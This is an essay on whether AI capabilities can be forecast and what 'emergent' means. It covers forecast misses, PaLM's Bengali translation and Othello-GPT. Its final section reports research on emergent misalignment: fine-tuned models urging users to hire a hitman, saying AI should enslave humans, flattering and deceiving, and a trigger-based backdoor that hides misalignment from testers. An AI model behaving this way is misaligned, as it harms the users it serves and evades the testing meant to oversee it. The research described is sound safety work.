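It is easier to predict how good models will be in general. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating the previous best by 5 points, which is about four months of progress at that rate.

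An index can rise smoothly even when the abilities behind it appear suddenly. If models fail each of 100 tests completely until they suddenly pass it, and the jumps come at different times, the average score rises one point at a time and looks gradual. Someone could predict next year's average quite well without knowing which tests the models will pass.

People have not predicted even the general trend very well. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

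Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters but still underestimated how fast models would improve. In 2025 he predicted that they would score 32% on FrontierMath, Epoch's test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that they would score 23% on a hard programming test by the end of 2026, but they reached 53% by the end of 2025.

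He gives two main reasons for these misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. If a score doubles every year from 2%, it reaches 32% after four years. Someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and adds two points a year will expect only 10%. Strict scoring of addition can lead to a similar mistake, because a small change in a low score can reflect a lot of learning.

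*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described faster progress than actually occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later revised this figure to about 75%. The actual rate was therefore within the range of published forecasts, though closer to the fast end than most people had thought likely.

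The misses show that most people did not foresee how fast models would improve, but they don't show that nobody could have. A long list of misses may also come from one mistake, because if progress in general is faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and company revenue will all be too low. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both of his errors, and he reports that his forecasts then became more accurate. That suggests the trend was fairly predictable in practice by then, for people who read the data correctly. It was harder to predict in early 2025, because there was too little data to tell a lasting change from a temporary one.

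Forecasts about famous mathematics problems are a different case. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

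Forecasters could extrapolate from low scores on FrontierMath, but every model had scored zero on the Millennium problems. This put forecasters in the same position as someone watching small models fail at three-digit addition. They could have noticed that models were getting better at easier mathematics, but nobody knew how much better a model had to be to solve a problem that no human had solved. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, became one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, but he may have guessed well without being able to derive it.

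## Abilities no one trained for, and whether to call them emergent

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Many other people use the word for an ability that nobody trained the model to have, whatever the model's size. It is hard to be sure that nobody did, because a language model learns from far more text than its developers could read, and they may have trained it on something without knowing.

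### Bengali on television

In April 2023 the American programme *60 Minutes* told viewers that a Google model had learned Bengali by itself. In the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), the presenter, Scott Pelley, makes this claim, describing Bengali as a language the program "was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google vice president, makes the slightly different claim that after very little prompting the model "can now translate all of Bengali". Pelley offers this as an example of "emergent properties", which he calls the most mysterious issue in AI.

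The model was PaLM. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that Google's own documentation lists Bengali in PaLM's training data. BuzzFeed News gives Bengali's share as 0.026% and Fox News as 0.006%. PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, so these shares are about 200 million and 47 million tokens. Even the smaller amount would fill dozens of books, so the presenter's claim is false.

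Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. A spokesman said that the model had been trained to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate or to answer questions. That claim is more reasonable, but in 2022 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had gone further, telling a conference that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". Parallel sentences are sentences paired with their translations, and developers of translation software normally rely on them.

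A few weeks after the broadcast, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), a study of how PaLM came to translate, contradicted Pichai. It lists 43,046 parallel texts for Bengali in the training data, compared with 6.6 million for French, about 150 times as many. Google could have found the Bengali examples by searching the data, though they may have contributed little, and PaLM may have learned most of what it needed from separate Bengali and English texts.

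GPT-3 could translate from French in 2020, although nobody had trained it specifically to translate. In her lecture slides, *Facts on LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2025) asks what would have to be missing from the training data before we called this emergent: word lists, translated word lists, parallel texts or French itself. PaLM's training data included both Bengali and parallel texts, so its ability to translate Bengali would count as untaught only by a lenient standard. Anyone who knew that GPT-3 could translate from French and had searched PaLM's training data could have predicted this ability.

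### A board game learned from lists of moves

Othello-GPT is a better example because its developers knew exactly what was in its training data. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can affect many squares.

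Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The lists named the squares in the order of play, without the rules, a picture of the board or the colour of any disc. The model learned to continue a game with a legal move almost every time. It still did so when the researchers removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data and tested the model on those games, so it had not just memorised games.

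The researchers suspected that the model was keeping track of the board. To check, they trained a probe, a much smaller network that predicts one piece of information from the model's activations, the numbers the model calculates while processing its input. The probe used the activations after each move to classify a given square as black, white or empty, and it was right about 98% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only about 74% of the time on a model whose parameters were still random, so most of the information came from what the model had learned.

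A probe can find information that the model never uses. The researchers therefore altered the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for positions that no real game could reach.

Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) then found that the record was simpler than it had seemed. The model stores each square as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Once the researchers looked for that, they could read a square from a weighted sum of the activations and change its recorded owner with simple addition.

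Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, call the evidence that this record causes the model's moves weak. That seems too harsh, since altering the record changed the moves, which would not have happened if the model ignored it. Their other doubt, about how the model works out the board, is more serious. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) concluded that the model probably uses many separate rules of thumb, each covering a small area, whereas a person needs only one rule about trapped lines for the whole board. One of the model's rules might be that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then B4 now belongs to that player.

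The two findings are compatible, because a model can keep an accurate record of the board by a very untidy method. But if it needs hundreds of local rules to do so, it has learned something less compact than "the rules of Othello".

Someone who knew the game could have guessed that a model would track the board, since this is a good way to work out which moves are legal. But no one could have predicted from the training program where in the network the record would be or what form it would take, and even the researchers who found it began by looking for a record of black and white pieces.

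### What AI researchers mean by "emergent"

Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, found at least four meanings of "emergent" in papers on language models and objected to each.

| An ability is emergent if | Objection |
|---|---|
| the model has it although nobody explicitly trained it to | No one can show this without searching the training data |
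| the model learned it from its training data | "Learned" would do |
| larger models have it and smaller ones do not | Larger models have more room to learn whatever is in the data |
| it appears suddenly, at a size nobody could foresee | The jump may come from the scoring, or from testing too few sizes |

The top two are nearly opposites, so two researchers could agree that an ability is emergent but disagree about where it came from. Berti and colleagues also found people using the word for everything a model learns while training to predict text, which would include spelling.

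Rogers and Luccioni give the most attention to abilities that nobody explicitly trained, because the phrase has two readings. It might mean that the developers did not know the relevant examples were in the data. ChatGPT, for instance, could produce plausible but often illegal chess moves, as one would expect of a model trained on many chess games from the web. They remark that if this counts as emergence, training a language model is a very expensive way to find out what is on the web.

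Or it might mean that the data contained nothing the ability could have come from. They knew of no evidence that any language model had such an ability, and no good method for finding any. Companies often keep their training data secret. Writing new test questions doesn't solve the problem, because a new question can closely resemble an old one. In three popular question sets, about 30% of the test items had near-duplicates in the sets' own training examples.

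That argument is strong against test scores from 2023 but weaker against some later results. In September 2026, an AI system solved a mathematics problem that no human had solved, so the solution cannot have been in its training data. This shows that a model can go well beyond that data, but it doesn't show an ability no one trained for, because developers deliberately train models to do mathematics.

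Rogers has also polled researchers on what they mean by emergence. In 2024 she reported that the most common answer was a property that the training data do not support, which she considers the sense with the least evidence behind it. Her slides summarise a survey of 220 researchers and doctoral students in language technology. Most equated emergence with generalisation, or doing well on cases unlike those in training, and most did not believe that language models have emergent properties. These answers are consistent, since people who set a demanding standard are more likely to conclude that language models don't meet it. But the answers are at least two years old, and the models have changed a great deal.

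Philosophers ordinarily use "emergent" in a less demanding sense. Rogers and Luccioni accept that language models have emergent properties in this sense, because nobody can yet explain what a model has learned by listing its parameters. They add that the same is true of a simple network that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that emergence in this sense is inherent in deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. It therefore doesn't distinguish language models from other such networks.

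### Asking for a shorter description

Krakauer and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute want a stricter definition of emergence, and they start from its role in science. An engineer can build a bridge without quantum mechanics, and a physicist can predict how water flows from its mass and pressure without following any molecule. In both cases a few system-level variables are enough, and more detail about the parts hardly improves the prediction.

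They treat this kind of coarse-graining as the minimum for emergence, much as Rizi does. Their definition includes neither surprise nor sudden change. The flow of water can be predicted from its pressure whether or not anyone finds that surprising.

They then distinguish two ways a system can come to have such variables. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple and nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce something complex. For example, squeezing a quartz crystal generates a voltage because of the way its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, although no one designed the atoms to do this and nothing selected them for it.

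In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system such as a brain, an economy or a language model absorbs structure from a complicated environment. Training adjusts every parameter of a language model individually, using an enormous amount of text that people have already organised. If the model then writes grammatical English, much of the order in its output was already in that text. Krakauer and colleagues note that people often call such abilities learned, trained or evolved instead of emergent.

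They still allow emergence in such systems. Their examples include flocking, because real birds acquired their habits through evolution. But a researcher can't establish emergence from behaviour alone, and has to describe both the behaviour of the whole and the mechanism among the parts that produces it.

They give five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold wherever the word applies:

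1. **Scaling.** Adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organisation, which people can describe more briefly.
2. **Criticality.** The system changes abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and the new state needs a new description.
3. **Compression.** The system holds a condensed version of its information and uses it to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. **New bases.** The system finds a small set of building blocks that it can combine to represent a great deal, as an alphabet does for words.
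5. **Generalisation.** What the system acquired for one task also works on others.

By these criteria, a sudden jump in a test score is weak evidence of emergence, even if the jump is real. A computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last line, and then work perfectly, but we wouldn't call it emergent. Criticality also requires a reorganisation inside the system, which a graph of scores cannot show. Physicists usually plot a change such as freezing against one simple quantity, temperature, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines billions of parameters with billions of words, all of which affect one another.

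Krakauer and colleagues reject another popular example of emergence, double descent. As some networks grow, their errors on new examples fall, then rise, then fall again. Fitting a simple curve to data can produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone is not a sign of emergence. They are more impressed by unpublished work from Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard on an image-recognition network, where the peak in errors coincided with a change in the statistical pattern of the connection strengths. They accept this as an emergent capability because the inside of the network changed along with its performance.

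The case for emergence also weakens as the training text supplies more information. If books and websites already describe most of the world, a model could in theory become very capable by storing a separate piece of machinery for each thing they mention. There would then be no shorter way to describe how it worked than to list every piece.

They find "provocative evidence" of emergence in language models but consider all of it incomplete. They think the most promising evidence is that some models form internal models of the world, such as Othello-GPT's representation of the game board.

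The board fits their definition well. Many different games lead to the same position, and anyone who knows the position and whose turn it is can list the legal moves without knowing the order of the earlier ones. The state of 64 squares is therefore enough to predict most of what a network with millions of parameters will do. The distinction between the two kinds of emergence also does not clearly rule out the board. Krakauer and colleagues exclude behaviour that training "programmed", but the researchers trained Othello-GPT to predict moves and never to represent a board. Nobody had made the board a target, just as nobody had made the quartz crystal's voltage one, although representing the board helped the network predict moves, while the voltage has no such use to the quartz.

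They distinguish all of this from emergent intelligence, which they define as solving many problems quickly with a few compact ideas. A calculator is capable but not intelligent, because it cannot adapt its method for square roots to anything else. In 2025 they saw little reason to expect language models to be intelligent. Models have since solved famous mathematics problems, but that alone would not refute their view, because they think a large enough stock of separate skills might also solve such problems. Their claim is about how a model reaches its answers, so only examining the model's internal workings could settle it.

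### The case for calling these abilities emergent

The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks the word "emergent" fits trained networks. An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the total through a simple function. We understand this completely, but we cannot use it to work out what the whole network will be able to do, or to trace an ability back to the neurons that produce it. A network's ability to recognise cats is spread across its weights, so it belongs to the whole network rather than to any single neuron.

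Havlík attributes this to nonlinearity. If one layer could only multiply its input by 2, and the next only by 3, the two together would do no more than a single layer that multiplied by 6. Any number of such layers would be equivalent to one. The simple function in each neuron prevents this, because its output is not proportional to its input. That lets the layers build complicated patterns, but it also makes the result of training very sensitive to the starting weights. Havlík cites a 2021 finding that changing one starting weight by a ten-billionth can affect the network as much as replacing them all.

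He compares this with Bedau's weak emergence, in which what a system will do can be found out only by simulating it. For a neural network he prefers the word "realisation", since we can find out what abilities a network will acquire only by training it.

His best example is grokking, which researchers at OpenAI described in 2022. They trained small networks that at first memorised the training examples, answering all of them correctly but doing no better than chance on new ones. When the researchers kept training for much longer, accuracy on new examples suddenly rose to nearly 100%. The size of the networks and the training examples had not changed, so neither can explain the improvement.

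Havlík regards the meanings that Rogers and Luccioni list as different aspects of one process rather than competing definitions. In a 2024 paper, Sheng Lu and colleagues concluded that supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning (using examples given in the prompt), together with memory and knowledge of language. Havlík replies that the input is part of the working network, and that at the level of neurons nothing distinguishes an example from the task itself.

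This is true, but it does not answer the point about prediction. If larger models get steadily better at learning from examples, their success on a task that comes with examples is less surprising, whichever neurons produce it.

Havlík is right that these abilities meet the minimum for emergence, and the critics agree. But by his standard everything a neural network can do is emergent, even poor image recognition. He also writes that nobody can deduce a network's ability to generalise from its neurons "in principle and even more so in practice", but his evidence only concerns how hard the deduction is. That doesn't make it impossible in principle, because carrying out the training would still give the answer.

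Sensitivity to starting weights is weaker evidence that a model's abilities are unpredictable than it seems, because replacing all the starting weights often produces a different network with much the same abilities. Similarly, in Schelling's game, the order of moves affected where the coins ended up much more than how separated they were. But Zhao and colleagues found that at some model sizes, the starting weights determined whether the model learned to add.

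In 2001, Ronald and Sipper reached the same verdict as Havlík by a different route. They applied their surprise test to networks that classify patterns, such as handwritten letters, and the networks passed. They were writing for engineers and had a practical reason for using the label "emergent". Some handwriting recognisers had developed "surprising allergies" after going on sale, and newspaper readers had laughed at a comic strip about the one in Apple's Newton, a handheld computer. Ronald and Sipper suggested that a company should test a product much more strictly if any part of it is emergent, since no theory shows where it will fail.

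It is less clear whether such a network would pass today, because few people now marvel at software that reads handwriting. If familiarity is enough to disqualify a system, as it seemed to be for simulated flocks, these networks no longer pass, even though they haven't changed. Most of them still pass if a system is disqualified only when the observer can explain its behaviour from the weights.

### Whether "learned" says enough

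Understanding a network better can strengthen or weaken the case for calling its behaviour emergent, depending on the definition. When researchers found a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT, they made its behaviour easier to predict without running the network. This strengthened the case under Krakauer and colleagues' definition but weakened it under Ronald and Sipper's, because it narrowed the gap between the weights and the behaviour. It also weakened Havlík's claim that there is no route from the weights to the behaviour. People who disagree about whether Othello-GPT is emergent may therefore agree on every fact about it.

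"Learned" avoids this confusion and is the better word for most abilities. It makes clear that the ability came from training on data, so the obvious next step is to look there. If the presenter of *60 Minutes* had said that PaLM had learned to translate Bengali, viewers would have known to look for an explanation in its training data.

But "learned" covers both memorising answers and finding a pattern behind them. In the grokking experiments, the networks had learned the training examples both before and after the sudden improvement. The word also covers both what developers trained a model to do and what it acquired along the way. Othello-GPT was trained to predict legal moves, and it also learned to keep a record of the board. "Emergent" could mark these differences if people used it as Krakauer and colleagues propose. Naming the internal variable and what it predicts would mark them more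 clearly, with or without the label.

Researchers have found few such variables in language models and are far from describing a model with only a handful of them. Krakauer and colleagues quote a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic that found "massive complexity" behind a model's responses even in relatively simple contexts.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) comes close to providing what Krakauer and colleagues want, at least for a simple ability. It describes a component inside the network that tracks the preceding token, and the formation of this component predicts when a small model will learn to continue a repeated pattern. But the component gave false alarms in an artificial language, so it predicts the ability only under some conditions.

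Translation is much more complicated than continuing a pattern. In the dispute over PaLM's ability to translate Bengali, Google called the ability emergent without identifying anything inside the model that would explain it. Its critics could explain much of the ability from the training data.

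## Narrow training that changed a model's behaviour broadly

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues reported on a language model they had fine-tuned on 6,000 pieces of computer code. None of the code was about how to treat people, yet the model began to recommend hiring a hitman and to say that AI should enslave humans. Searching the training data, as Google's critics did with PaLM, would have been less help here.

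Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. A misaligned model behaves in harmful ways that its developers did not intend, even when the user asks for nothing harmful.

The team discovered the effect by accident, as Betley recounts in *On Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz. They had trained models to write insecure code for an earlier project, which tested whether models can describe their own habits. When the team also asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low scores, so the team checked whether the scores were accurate.

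### The experiment and its controls

The team trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples in which a user asked for help with code and received code with a security flaw, without any warning. After the training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected.

They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An ordinary copy of GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. According to the article's supplement, answers below 30 counted as misaligned, and the team threw out incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did.

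Comparisons with other models narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code alone did not cause the misalignment. Models trained on the same insecure code mostly did not become misaligned either when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security. This second comparison is more informative because the code was identical and only the request had changed. Betley and colleagues concluded that the model was learning from the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

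The third comparison used models trained to comply with harmful requests. These models did comply, but they did not become hostile to people who asked innocent questions. The insecure-code models did become hostile in this way, yet they usually still refused harmful requests.

Fine-tuning on numbers instead of code also produced misalignment. The team told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue lists of numbers. Many of the numbers it added had bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o on the number lists, without the instruction. That copy gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the lists.

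The rates vary widely between models. Some of the figures below come from a follow-up study by James Chua and colleagues, which Betley's team cited to its referees in the published peer reviews.

| Model | What it was fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Insecure code | Almost none |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | About 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Bad medical advice | 48% |
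| Qwen3-32B | Bad medical advice | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | Bad legal advice | 5% |

The misalignment rates also depend on the questions. The team wrote and preregistered 48 more questions, and a referee pointed out that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to these about 3% of the time or less. The team responded by reporting much higher rates for GPT-4.1, and argued that the exact figure matters little if a model ever tells users to harm themselves. That is a fair point about safety, but anyone trying to predict the effect needs to know how large it is.

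### Asking researchers beforehand

Before publishing, the team gave researchers who had not heard of the work a long list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each one would be. The list mixed the real results with other plausible ones. Evans reported that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility towards humans.

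Few other cases have such a good record of what people expected. The Allensbach Institute asked East Germans only after their revolution whether they had expected it. The researchers surveyed about this result did not know which outcome was real, so they could not adjust their memories to fit it.

The survey was small, though. Evans calls it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, and his announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, gives no figures. It also measured only how surprising researchers found the result. Judging an outcome that somebody has described is easier than thinking of it unprompted, so a researcher who found the result unsurprising might never have predicted it. Evans knows of no theory that predicted it.

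When the paper came out, some people said the result was obvious. One argued that a model trained to work against its users in one area would naturally do so in others. Evans pointed to the survey in reply. Others had better claims to have expected something like it. Colin Fraser had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but the result still surprised him. A commenter called Roon was surprised by how far the effect of bad code had spread, but not that such a thing could happen, because chatbots take their personalities from characters in their training text.

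Yudkowsky, who had complained that "emergent" explains nothing, wrote that he would not have predicted this outcome. He thought it might be the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that a model's good qualities are linked.

The journal's referees disagreed too. One found the jump from insecure code to misanthropy very surprising. Another did not, because Andy Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a single direction inside a model controls whether it refuses harmful requests. The referee argued that narrow training could easily change a single control like this. But a model that had merely stopped refusing would behave like the ones in the third comparison, and the insecure-code models did not. The referee also offered this explanation after seeing the result.

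Before 2025, anyone who shared Roon's view of chatbots could have guessed that bad examples might bring out a bad character. Nobody seems to have guessed that examples with unexplained security flaws would be enough, although a team with access to GPT-4o could have found out just by fine-tuning it on them and asking it a few unrelated questions.

### A character inside the model

The first detailed explanation came from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most.

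A feature named "toxic persona" did the most to make the original model misaligned. In the pretraining text, quotations from morally questionable characters activated it most strongly. Training on insecure code strengthened it, and it was then active on questions unrelated to code. Other features that influenced misalignment related to sarcasm, including joke advice on what not to do.

Researchers test whether a feature causes the behaviour by "steering" the model, which means strengthening or weakening that feature while the model is answering. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering also brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the source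 of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) made the effect easier to study. GPT-4o wrote harmless questions on a topic such as medicine, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one (Soligo, 2025). Models trained on the wrong answers were misaligned up to 40% of the time but remained coherent.

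Very small changes to a model were enough. A network stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. Instead of adjusting a whole table W₀, one can leave it as it is and add the product of a column of numbers A and a row of numbers B:

W = W₀ + AB

If the table has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers, but A and B together have only 10,000. Such an addition in just one place in the model could cause emergent misalignment.

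The same researchers then looked for a direction in the activations that distinguishes misaligned answers from aligned ones. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice had nearly the same direction. Most of the cosine similarities between these directions were above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. Removing the direction reduced the misalignment.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

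A model trained on bad medical advice could in principle learn to be harmful only about medicine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that this narrow change is harder to learn than the broad one. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), they looked for ways to avoid the broad change by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

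KL = Σ p × ln(p/q)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to a question about marriage 1% of the time (q), and the fine-tuned model does so 40% of the time (p). The harmful answers contribute 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.01) = 1.48 and the harmless ones 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.99) = −0.30, for a penalty of about 1.2. If the fine-tuned model answers the question as before, the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore pushes training towards the narrow change, which ordinary training does not particularly favour.

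Evans suggests that the broad change comes more naturally because the model has learned from its training text what sorts of people exist, and fine-tuning shifts it towards a character who would have written the new examples. A generally malicious programmer would write code with hidden flaws, and so would somebody who is kind and honest about everything except Python, but people of the second sort hardly ever appear in books or on websites.

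In an invented example, the text might contain 1,000 generally malicious characters for each one who is malicious only in code. Both kinds would write the same insecure code, so after seeing it, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 that the writer is generally malicious. If the user asked for the flaws, a helpful teacher could also have written the code, and helpful teachers are far more common than either kind of malicious character. That would explain why the control models stayed well behaved.

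This is a good explanation, but it came after the result, and Evans does not claim that it is complete. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to find a narrow solution by varying how fast the model learned. None of their runs learned the task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere, which fits the explanation.

### Whether one direction makes it emergent

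If a single internal variable controls how malicious a model is on every subject, it resembles the few system-level variables that Krakauer and colleagues require for emergence. Researchers could then use that variable to tell how malicious the model is, without examining its billions of parameters.

However, the evidence for a single variable has become weaker. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared directions from models trained on more varied data. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, so they were essentially unrelated. They then removed directions from a model trained on bad medical advice, which was misaligned 4.5% of the time. Removing the model's own direction lowered this rate to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code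 model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

They also doubt that the model takes on a generally evil character. After fine-tuning on insecure code, models behaved worst on questions that resembled the training data. Models that were just told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Even adding a random word fragment to the end of a question could change how harmful the answers were, and the shared direction did not reliably predict these changes.

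*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths matched, the models could switch repeatedly between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

Steering experiments show that a variable can change behaviour, but not that it is enough to predict it. Pressing a car's accelerator speeds it up, but you can't work out the car's speed from the pedal's position alone, because speed also depends on the gear and the hill. Othello-GPT's record of the board is a better example of what the physicists want, since the legal moves follow from it. The toxic persona feature indicates at most that malicious answers are more likely. One direction may come close to being a proper system-level variable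 for models trained on various kinds of bad advice, but so far there isn't one for emergent misalignment in general.

Betley's team did not mean "emergent" in this sense. The referee who was not surprised called the word "hype" and a misuse of a term from the study of complex systems, and suggested "narrow-to-wide misalignment", which is clumsier but describes what happened. The team first replied that too many other papers already used the name. Later they appealed to Wei and colleagues' definition, which requires that smaller models lack the ability. That definition fits the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but Turner and colleagues found that the effect, although it generally gets stronger with size, is present in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

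### Predicting the spread from the data

By 2026 several groups were trying to predict the effect before training. Li and colleagues ran the original model on the examples it would be trained on and on 822 questions from real users. They measured how far the model's activations for each question were from its average activations for the examples. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to questions that had been closer to that average. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as distance rose.

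That is a strong result, though two choices make it look stronger than it is. The researchers averaged the questions in groups of up to 20, which smooths out noise, and reported results from the layer of each network where the method worked best. More importantly, the method predicts which questions will get the worst answers once a dataset has made a model misaligned, but not whether the dataset will do that, which a developer would want to know first.

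Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested that directly. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery and deception. Some datasets were harmless, some contained subtle misbehaviour, and others mixed bad examples into ordinary training data. The forecaster had to give the probability that a given dataset would make a given model clearly worse in a particular way. The final test used the five most capable models, with datasets the forecaster had not seen.

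Leading AI models did badly when simply asked to predict whether training would make behaviour worse. Chen and colleagues measured how often the models gave a higher probability to a case where the behaviour got worse than to one where it did not. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. Models asked to predict the effect of training on themselves scored 0.45.

A more structured method scored 0.80. One AI model searched the dataset for harmful patterns, and another rated how consistently these encouraged each kind of bad behaviour. A simple formula then combined the ratings with how often that behaviour had emerged in earlier experiments and how often the model already showed it. The formula relied almost entirely on the highest rating for any kind of bad behaviour. A dataset that strongly encouraged flattery, for example, also raised the formula's prediction for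 deception, as one would expect if bad qualities tend to occur together.

The method also beat forecasters that were shown how training on the same data had changed weaker models. For this purpose, reading the data worked better than extrapolating from small models to large ones, which is how developers usually forecast abilities.

A method with a score of 0.80 still makes many mistakes. The behaviour got worse in about 22% of the test cases, so forecasting a 22% chance for every case would give an average squared error of about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78), compared with 0.13 for the method. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, the method was right 70% of the time. Each dataset had only 1,000 examples, and the tests were multiple-choice. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data, the models usually did better on those tests, but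 the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

Forecasters also need to agree on what they are predicting. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* found that the usual tests reported emergent misalignment in a small model trained on harmless data, and that many of the answers counted as emergent misalignment were not examples of it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models on thirteen datasets and found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways.

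Results also vary with the details of training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, whereas every model that Soligo's team tested became misaligned. It also found that stopping training early usually avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Betley and colleagues had doubted that this would work, because their model was still getting better at writing insecure code when the misalignment appeared.

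### Whether good training spreads too

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that good examples can sometimes improve a model's behaviour broadly, just as bad ones can worsen it. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training models directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores on it, but separate audits showed no benefit.

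This complicates the finding that training affects similar questions most. Training on the examples closest to the test improved the model's behaviour elsewhere less than training on examples in which the model explained to somebody else what was right. What the examples imply about the model's reasons seems to matter as much as their subject, as with the insecure code that users had asked for.

Training a model to behave well is not reliable, however. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Good behaviour learned early may not last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models, one of which had extra text about well-behaved AI in its main training data. That model behaved better at first, but after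 fine-tuning on bad advice it became misaligned like the others.

A developer today can therefore make a rough forecast. Training a model on examples in which an assistant quietly harms the user is risky whatever their subject, and the model will probably behave worst on questions that resemble them. No one can yet reliably predict how often the model will misbehave, or whether good examples will improve its behaviour beyond the cases they cover.

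Fine-tuning the model and testing it gives a better answer, but testing can still miss misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained some models to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain trigger. Those models were misaligned when the trigger was present and seemed normal without it, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.
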